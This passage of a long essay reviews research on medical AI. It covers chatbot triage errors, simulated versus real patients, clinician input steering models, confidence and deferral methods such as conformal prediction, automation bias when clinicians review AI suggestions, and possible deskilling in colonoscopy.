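Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

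Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told NPR that only the first had used the phrase "the worst headache I've ever had" (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it started.

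The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. In two other conversations, the model first gave the right answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details.

People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than chance. One participant trusted the AI because it "seemed pretty confident". Others noticed a mistake and redirected the conversation, which suggests that some people with no medical training can correct a chatbot.

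### Simulated patients did not predict the results

Bean and colleagues also tested whether simpler methods would have revealed these problems. The models did much better on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions than the participants who used them did on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

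The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants. Their choices were also far too alike. Each of the three models had ten conversations per scenario, and in 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Their accuracy on a scenario only weakly predicted real participants' accuracy at choosing care, and did not predict their accuracy at naming conditions. This weakens the evidence from studies like MIRA's, in which a second AI agent played the patient.

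The participants weren't ill, which could have affected the results either way. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels without reading a description, but may be too frightened to describe it well. The models are also old. OpenAI told NPR that it had since dealt with some of the concerns, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context and recognising when someone may need urgent care. If so, a newer model might bring up some of the 26 answers that never came up in conversation. For the other 35, people would have to understand and use its advice, and only a test with people can show whether they do.

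LLMs' interviewing may also be improving more slowly than their medical knowledge. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a test built on simulated psychiatric patients, the best LLMs outscored a group of only eight human experts on diagnostic rigour and appropriateness of treatment. But the experts interviewed better, scoring 4.25 against 3.72 for the best model.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) typed clearly written cases into OpenAI's ChatGPT Health themselves instead of having users do it. They ran the test between 9 and 11 January 2026, just after the tool's launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

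Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Three physicians set the correct levels in advance. The researchers then ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a misleading comment about how serious the symptoms were.

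In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The tool also advised 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. In 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies, including strokes and severe allergic reactions, it never under-triaged (advised less urgent care than the patient needed).

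The 52% comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency that was still developing, but it can't show how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

Extra context sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. Test results and other findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly by preventing unnecessary visits. They didn't reduce under-triage of emergencies, which was 56% with them and 47% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In borderline cases, 13% of answers changed when a misleading comment was added, such as a friend saying "it's nothing serious", compared with 3% without one. Nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable.

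The most worrying effect involved a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message described only his symptoms and history, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When it also included normal blood tests, which are no guide to suicide risk, the banner never appeared. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), US users can now connect their medical records and Apple Health data. These records could supply much of what people forget to mention, but they would also give the model many more normal results that are irrelevant to the problem.

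### The same cases in other formats

According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI replied that people don't use the tool this way, because it is meant for conversations in which users add details when asked follow-up questions. Other triage tests have the same limitation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required each message to contain all the facts needed for the right answer, so the chatbots didn't need to ask for more. But in the transcripts Bean and colleagues read, fewer than half of the people who began with an incomplete description added to it later in the conversation.

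*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the 60 original cases with six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The study varied the wording of each case and whether the model answered with a letter or in its own words. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the emergencies.

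| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, including a letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The 17% doesn't show that newer models are safer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic version of each case, without misleading comments or other variations. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those four emergencies (25%). They also tested the models directly, not inside the ChatGPT Health product.

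Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage included advice to be seen that day. A typical answer for ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The judges scored this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this kind of advice safe, and disagreed with the three physicians in the original study, who had thought the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department.

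An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The researchers withdrew that claim after the fuller test and now conclude only that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format. They want future tests to let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers before anyone scores its advice.

Conditional advice may be reasonable and still fail in practice. A patient has to own a ketone meter and read the result correctly, or notice the instruction for people without a meter, and then go to hospital. Participants in Bean's study often failed to use much simpler advice.

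### When the doctor steers the answer

What doctors type can also change a model's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models at various reasoning settings, making 21 versions in all. They gave each version the case alone, then the case with a simulated clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis.

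When the clinician's list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of that gain must come from copying the list. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The rate for GPT-4o, the oldest of the well-known models in the study, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

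The misleading lists also included harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its high reasoning setting. When the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average fell from 32% to 5%. Telling three newer models that the clinician was unsure recovered much of their lost diagnostic accuracy.

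Suppose a doctor believes a breathless patient has pneumonia when he has a clot in his lung. She types her diagnosis into a model and asks for a second opinion. If the model returns a well-argued list with pneumonia at the top, she may take it as independent support, become more confident in her mistake and stop looking for a clot. She would then have been better off without the second opinion.

### What a clinician can repair

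A clinician is most useful when the patient's description is incomplete, but only if she talks to the patient herself. She can then ask when a headache began, examine the patient and give the model a proper history. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that clinicians diagnose patients from disorganised, incomplete information every day and still do it better than LLMs in real triage.

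A doctor can also interpret the answer better than most patients can. Bean's participants chose among the suggested conditions almost at random, whereas a doctor should know which of them fits the symptoms and which needs urgent care. But she may steer the model towards her own mistake. She can reduce that risk by withholding her opinion until the model has answered, although the facts she chooses to give it may still reflect what she already believes.

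An individual clinician can do little about a model that performs worse on her hospital's patients, as with the pneumonia algorithm that failed outside its first hospital. The Michigan researchers had to compare the alerts from Epic's model with what happened to thousands of patients to find out how many sepsis cases it missed.

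## Whether AI can tell which cases to hand over

Dividing cases between software and clinicians works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and clinicians do well on the cases they receive. The earlier 1,000-case example, in which the two together got 946 right, depends on both assumptions. Researchers have tested each one, mostly in separate studies.

### Signs of doubt from an LLM

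The simplest signal is stated confidence, the number a model generates, such as "90%", when a user asks how likely its answer is to be correct. Any chatbot can be asked for one, but the number is generated text like the answer itself and need not match how often the model is right.

As an LLM writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is a reasonable measure of confidence in answer B. Token probabilities are harder to interpret in free text, where the same diagnosis can be worded in several ways. For example, a model might start its answer with "pneumonia" with 40% probability, "bacterial" (bacterial pneumonia) with 30%, and "heart" (heart failure) with 30%. The total probability of pneumonia is 70%, but the most likely first word has a probability of only 40%.

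Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, tried to fix this by training a medical image model to spread its probability over a list of possible answers instead of writing one. They compared it with a model that learned from the same images to write its answers. The new model's error in its reported probabilities was 9 to 126 times smaller in three of the four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. But it also got more feedback from each image during training, so the change of format may not explain all of the improvement.

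A third signal is whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If eight attempts produce four different answers, the model is probably guessing. But repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this signal with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight answers agreed on 59% of MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set of questions, the model was unanimous 29% of the time, and 79.0% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

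The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | MedQA | Medical questions from MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.585 | 0.651 |
| Token probabilities, averaged over the whole response | 0.400 | 0.474 |
| Agreement among the first eight answers | 0.677 | 0.698 |
| Wang and colleagues' combined score | 0.696 | 0.704 |

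None of these methods is good. Token probabilities did worse than guessing, perhaps because their average over a long explanation mostly measures how predictable the wording is.

The combined score uses the record of how the answers came to agree. For questions with a unanimous answer, Wang and colleagues also had the system search for evidence against that answer and then answer again. Across three sets of questions, the system changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. That difference is useful, but the system still kept at least 73% of its unanimous wrong answers. A larger model would make fewer unanimous mistakes on MedQA, though those might be just as hard to detect.

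### A conformal example

Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities to produce a set of diagnoses instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the right diagnosis at a rate the hospital chooses, such as 80%.

The hospital starts with past patients whose diagnosis it knows, and records the probability the model gave to the right one. Suppose that for nine patients these were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each patient's score is 1 minus this probability, so a high score means the model did badly. From lowest to highest, the scores are

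0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

For an 80% guarantee with nine past patients, the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. The set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which is a probability of at least 0.30.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Clot in the lung | Set | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Pneumonia | The software answers |
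| Patient B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Pneumonia, heart failure | The software defers |

The guarantee comes from ranking the patients by score. If a new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, she is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places. In eight of those places her score is no higher than the cut-off, so there is an 80% chance that the set includes her true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets and defers more often.

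But the 80% is an average over all patients, and the rate can be lower for those the software decides alone. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a single diagnosis, which is right for 45 of them, and the sets for the other 40 include the right diagnosis for 35. The overall rate is 80%, but the software is wrong for 15 of the 60 patients it decides alone. The average can also hide a low rate in one group of patients. If the sets included the right diagnosis for 85% of 900 adults and 35% of 100 children, the overall rate would again be 80%.

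Wang and colleagues used a related method that limits the error rate among the questions the system answers, which is closer to what a hospital needs. With the limit set at 15%, the system could answer about 55% of the questions on which it was unanimous, or 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of its answers were wrong.

Both guarantees no longer hold when new patients differ from the ones the hospital used to set the cut-off, which could happen when flu season starts or a clinic begins seeing children. They could also fail when the vendor replaces the model. Mixing data from several sources doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues combined MedQA with the MMLU-Pro questions, their method could no longer certify any answers, because the error rates among unanimous answers differed too much between the two sets.

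### An option to abstain

Perhaps a model could abstain when it can't answer a question reliably. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, EACL, 2026) tested this on MedQA and a private set of clinical questions. It used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with an important detail removed, and one with both changes. Removing the crystals from the gout question, for example, would leave it unclear whether the man had gout.

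Accurate models often failed to abstain when they should have. Adding the option to abstain made most models more uncertain, as measured by the size of their conformal sets. Part of this increase may occur simply because the extra option gives each set one more possible member. Removing a crucial detail had much less effect on uncertainty. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. With reasoning mode switched on, the Qwen models were slightly more accurate and abstained a little less.

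The researchers also asked people to judge some of the questions with missing details, and these judges considered abstaining the right choice for 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where it should have, and 71.43% of its abstentions were justified. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on 7, correctly on 5. Picking 7 of the 49 at random would also be right about 5 times on average, so in this check the model chose when to abstain no better than chance.

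The study included GPT-4.1 but not OpenAI's reasoning models, because OpenAI doesn't release their token probabilities. A hospital that buys such a model may also lack access to them. Giving the model an explicit option to abstain is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

### Ill patients whom the software confidently clears

A confidence threshold can also fail in medical models that aren't LLMs. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied networks that estimate which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has, using chest X-rays and measurements from the patient's record. If confidence is a good guide, a network should do better on the remaining cases as it hands over those with the lowest confidence.

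Deferring cases often lowered a model's score instead. MedFuse, the best of the standard networks, scored 0.739 at ranking patients with a condition above those without it when it kept every case, but averaged only 0.705 across different amounts of deferral.

MedFuse's calibration looked excellent overall, with an average error of about 2 percentage points, but the average error was 49 points among patients who had the condition and 9 among those who didn't. The program from earlier that gave every patient a 5% chance of disease was perfectly calibrated, yet its estimate for each ill patient was 95 points too low. This suggests that MedFuse's 49-point error partly reflects how hard it is to tell ill patients from healthy ones, and not only badly judged confidence.

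Either way, deferral doesn't protect these patients. A 5% estimate looks like a confident "healthy", so a threshold that hands over only uncertain cases would leave all the ill patients with the software.

Lechuga López and colleagues gave rare conditions more weight in training. MedFuse's average score under deferral rose to 0.764, but few of the gains for individual conditions were statistically significant, and overall calibration got worse. The data came from one collection of records, so other hospitals may get different results. A hospital could check its own system by counting how many patients with each condition are among the cases the software keeps.

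### Unfamiliar images

Learned deferral was meant to improve on a simple threshold. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five measures of uncertainty on about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres.

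On familiar images, both learned methods at first became more accurate on the remaining images as they deferred more, but accuracy began to fall once one had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. With three of the five uncertainty measures, accuracy rose as the model deferred more, as it should. With a fourth, MC Dropout, accuracy fell steadily.

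The researchers then blurred the test images or added visual noise. Blurring made little difference to most methods. With noise, only two uncertainty measures still worked, and one of those gave values so small that setting a threshold would be impractical. The other was SWAG, which runs each image through ten slightly different versions of the same network and measures how much their answers vary.

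SWAG looks like the better choice when image quality changes, but the test left out the main advantage of learning to defer, which is learning which cases a clinician handles well. The learned methods couldn't do this because they had no data on any clinician's mistakes and used a fixed penalty for deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera that wasn't in the training data, but every model classified these so badly that the researchers saw no point in testing deferral. A hospital with a new camera therefore needs to check that the model works with it before relying on any measure of the model's uncertainty.

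### When to commit to a diagnosis

In a conversation, software also has to determine when it has enough information to name a diagnosis. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to follow a conversation led by a clinician. The model can't ask questions, and after every two utterances it either defers or names a diagnosis.

Records of conversations include the final diagnosis but not when it became clear. To estimate this, the researchers had a model guess the diagnosis eight times at each point in a conversation. They looked for the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which at least six of the eight guesses were correct at every point until the end. DoC learned to defer before that point and to name the diagnosis from then on.

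In further training, DoC gained 1 point if its first diagnosis was right, lost 4.5 if it was wrong and lost 1.5 if it never gave one. On these points alone, giving a diagnosis has a better expected score than giving none when the diagnosis has more than a 55% chance of being right. Other rewards encouraged DoC to diagnose early and to keep a correct diagnosis.

The researchers tested DoC on 60 simulated emergency calls and 69 conversations from medical history-taking exams. They also tested two much larger models, released in July and September 2026, without special training and with reasoning switched off.

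| | First diagnosis right, emergencies | Later errors, emergencies | First diagnosis right, exams | Later errors, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 76.7% | 16.4% | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 17.9% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 18.1% | 48.8% | 53.9% |

"Later errors" are the share of outputs, from the first diagnosis onwards, that didn't give the right diagnosis. DoC did well for its size, but in the exam conversations all three models' first diagnoses were wrong about half the time. Even recent models, at least when used this way, often give a diagnosis too early.

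A clinician certified as an emergency medical technician read the 60 emergency transcripts in stages and also chose when to commit to a diagnosis. The clinician's first diagnosis was right in 68.3% of cases, compared with 75.0% for DoC, but after the whole conversation the clinician was right in 90.0% and DoC in 80.0%. DoC might therefore help most by suggesting possible diagnoses early, as long as the clinician still listened to the rest of the conversation.

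The clinician then reviewed DoC's outputs and rated them helpful in 35 cases, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20, most often because the diagnosis was wrong. These ratings are one person's opinion, and the clinician knew the correct diagnoses when making them. This is still a poor result for a tool designed to give an output only when it has enough evidence.

### What clinicians do when AI abstains

Even if the AI chose perfectly which cases to hand over, it would still matter how clinicians handle them. Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians decide these cases as they would without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 US clinicians, most of them hospital doctors.

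Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. A patient could have any combination of the three. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all the AI's predictions or only the reliable ones. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each unreliable prediction.

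The researchers, rather than an algorithm, chose what to hide. They picked 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and the AI was right on only 10% of those. The table covers only these predictions.

| | Correct diagnoses | Missed diagnoses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| Wrong AI prediction shown | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| AI abstained | 64% | 46% | 21% |

Hiding the AI's bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence for deferral. But clinicians missed more diagnoses and raised fewer false alarms when the AI abstained than when they worked without it. Missed diagnoses are a share of the conditions patients had, and false alarms are a share of those they didn't have. If 100 patients had heart failure and 100 didn't, clinicians without AI would miss 39 cases and wrongly diagnose 27 patients, for 66 mistakes. When the AI abstained, they would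 miss 46 and wrongly diagnose 21, for 67 mistakes.

The rise from 39% to 46% is a relative increase of 18% and could be due to chance. Missed treatments had a relative increase of 35%, which was statistically significant. Everyone saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison.

The clinicians also found these 28 judgements hard without AI. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 80% on the predictions the AI mostly got right. Deferral systems should show the same pattern, so a hospital that uses clinicians' overall accuracy to predict their accuracy on deferred cases will probably overestimate it.

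### Why silence may be read as reassurance

Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing, since many medical tools alert them only when they detect a problem. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this misunderstanding. Before seeing any AI output, clinicians in the abstention group had to answer a question correctly, confirming that a deferral meant the patient "may or may not" have the condition. Even knowing this, they could still have been influenced by a blank space next to two confident scores.

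The visible scores may also have mattered. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. The researchers' remaining explanation is that abstention made cases seem harder and led clinicians to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more mistakes. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale versus 1.17 without AI. But it isn't obvious why slower, more analytical thinking would produce more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms, whereas the other two explanations predict both.

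The message "The model defers to you" leaves out why the model is deferring and what the clinician should do. A better message might be "No estimate for heart failure. This program is often wrong about patients like this one. Please assess heart failure yourself." It could also include the proportion of past patients without an estimate who turned out to have heart failure, such as 4 in 10. A clinician who read that would find it harder to treat the missing estimate as reassuring.

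The software could also prompt clinicians to record their own judgement on all three conditions before it shows any scores. The scores then couldn't influence their first answer, though this would take longer and they could still change their minds afterwards.

Another option is to hide every prediction for a patient when one of them is unreliable. That would remove the contrast between a score and a blank, but it would also hide useful predictions. The 28 unreliable predictions concerned 23 patients, and the AI's other 41 predictions for those patients were mostly right. Where the AI's predictions were reliable, clinicians' accuracy rose from 80% without them to about 85% with them.

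Jabbour and colleagues tested only one message, so nobody knows yet which of these changes would work. A trial could randomly assign clinicians to different messages. It would need to count missed diagnoses and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy barely changed in the original study.

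## Whether clinicians catch AI errors

When software gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, the patient depends on a clinician to notice. But review can also introduce errors, because the clinician may change a correct answer.

### When review helps

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overrides a share *o* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is

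*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first part is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she introduces.

Suppose a clinician corrects 50% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, an AI with a 10% error rate makes 100 mistakes. She corrects 50 of them but introduces errors in 27 of the 900 correct answers, which leaves 77 errors, or 7.7%. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, she corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes but introduces errors in about 29 of the 980 correct answers, so the error rate nearly doubles, to 3.9%.

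In this example, the reviewer introduces as many errors as she corrects when the AI's error rate is about 5.7%. As the software improves, reviewers must be more careful about overriding it. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects more than she introduces only if she overrides fewer than about 1% of the correct outputs.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful. At the 2% error rate, she corrects 10 errors and introduces 29, so review is worthwhile if the errors she corrects are on average at least 2.9 times as harmful as those she introduces. Patients would be better off with her review if, for example, the 10 were overdoses and the 29 were unnecessary blood tests. At the 10% rate, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 27, but patients would be safer without her review if the 50 were wrong billing codes and the 27 were deleted allergy warnings.

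The 50% and 3% are invented, but several experiments give some idea of the real figures.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard label that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with the group sizes in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The break-even rates follow from the formula.

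| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Very experienced readers corrected 45.5% of the AI's errors, close to the 50% in the example, while inexperienced readers corrected about a fifth. All three groups rejected 18% to 20% of the AI's correct suggestions. At those rates, even the very experienced readers would improve on an AI only if it were wrong on more than roughly 28% of mammograms.

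That is probably too pessimistic. Radiologists can reasonably disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so many of the rejected suggestions may not have been mistakes that would harm a patient. The study also didn't test the radiologists without suggestions, and they might have misjudged some of the mammograms anyway.

Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. These errors lead to needless tests, as with the thyroid nodule, rather than missed cancers.

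Emanuel and colleagues, who argue for autonomous AI, expect experts to override correct advice often. Medical Economics reports that their essay cites algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies of this tendency have found it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The mammogram readers don't fit this pattern. The most experienced readers rejected wrong suggestions most often, yet they rejected correct ones slightly less often than the inexperienced readers did. However, there were only five readers in the most experienced group. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's notes give more support to Emanuel's view, since their edits made diagnoses worse more often than better.

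### A model with a built-in bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and made three judgements about the cause of each, as in the group's study of abstention two years later.

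Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI. Of the next six, three came with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the resulting accuracy.

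| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model and heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% |

Unlike the mammogram study, this one shows that bad advice can be worse than no advice. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with the biased model, mostly because they diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Each question was a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing at random would have been right half of the time.

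The heatmaps recovered about 2 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice. But a heatmap only helps someone who knows what a sensible one looks like, and these participants weren't radiologists. Two-thirds of them also didn't know that AI could be biased for or against particular groups of patients.

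### Trained doctors and a misleading chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

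Doctors with the original advice chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the altered advice. The two groups' scores for diagnostic reasoning, which also covered use of evidence and choice of next steps, were 84.9% and 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it was right in about 62% of the altered ones. Doctors who read the bad advice probably did worse, because the 62% includes doctors who never looked at it and so couldn't be misled.

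However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much harm the bad advice did. If these doctors would have got 70% of the three altered cases right alone, the bad advice would have lowered their score by about 8 percentage points, and the other 20 or so points of the gap would have come from the good advice given to the other group. The trial does show that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training.

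GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. In practice, a newer model would make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones might be harder to spot. Under the formula, both changes would make review less worthwhile, unless the remaining mistakes were unusually serious.

### More errors than clinicians normally meet

AI advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The error rate was 30% in the second set of mammograms, and half of the AI-assisted cases in the 2023 study used a biased model. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* analyzes a 2021 experiment with 22 Japanese physicians, in which the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses omitted the correct one in 8 of 16 cases. Researchers include so many errors because,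 if only 2% of suggestions were wrong, a doctor would have to read about 150 cases to see three errors.

But such high error rates overstate the total harm from AI. Clinicians in the 2023 study were right 73.0% of the time without AI, 75.9% with the ordinary model and 61.7% with the biased one. If the biased model were used for half of their patients and the ordinary model for the rest, their overall accuracy would be 68.8%, lower than without AI. If the biased model were used for only one patient in ten, their accuracy would be 74.5%, and the AI would help on balance.

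The same error rates probably make clinicians look better at catching errors than they are. A doctor who has just seen two bad suggestions in five cases has reason to check the sixth carefully, while one who has signed 200 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a bad one. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera and colleagues at Yale say that the usual time pressure on clinicians is likely to make errors from automation bias worse. Frequent errors could also make people too suspicious of correct advice, so the experiments may overstate how often clinicians wrongly override it.

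Doctors who read written cases in experiments cannot question or examine the patient. A doctor who knows that her patient takes ibuprofen could catch an error that a reader could not if the written case omitted the drug. The experiments may therefore understate the share of errors that doctors catch for patients they know well, though they probably overstate it for drafts that doctors sign by the dozen.

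### Losing the skill to check

Relying on AI could also make clinicians worse at spotting its mistakes over time. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks possible growths on screen during the examination. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that finding more adenomas lowers patients' risk of developing or dying from bowel cancer.

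Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, looking only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the doctors would miss them in 60 more patients per 1,000 at the later rate. The confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

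That last condition matters because the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so the patients could have differed. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors had 3.6 times the odds of finding an adenoma in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma, but seasonal changes or unrecorded differences between patients could explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

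Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to seeing a box appear around each growth, and so search less hard when the software is off. That would harm patients just as much as a loss of skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

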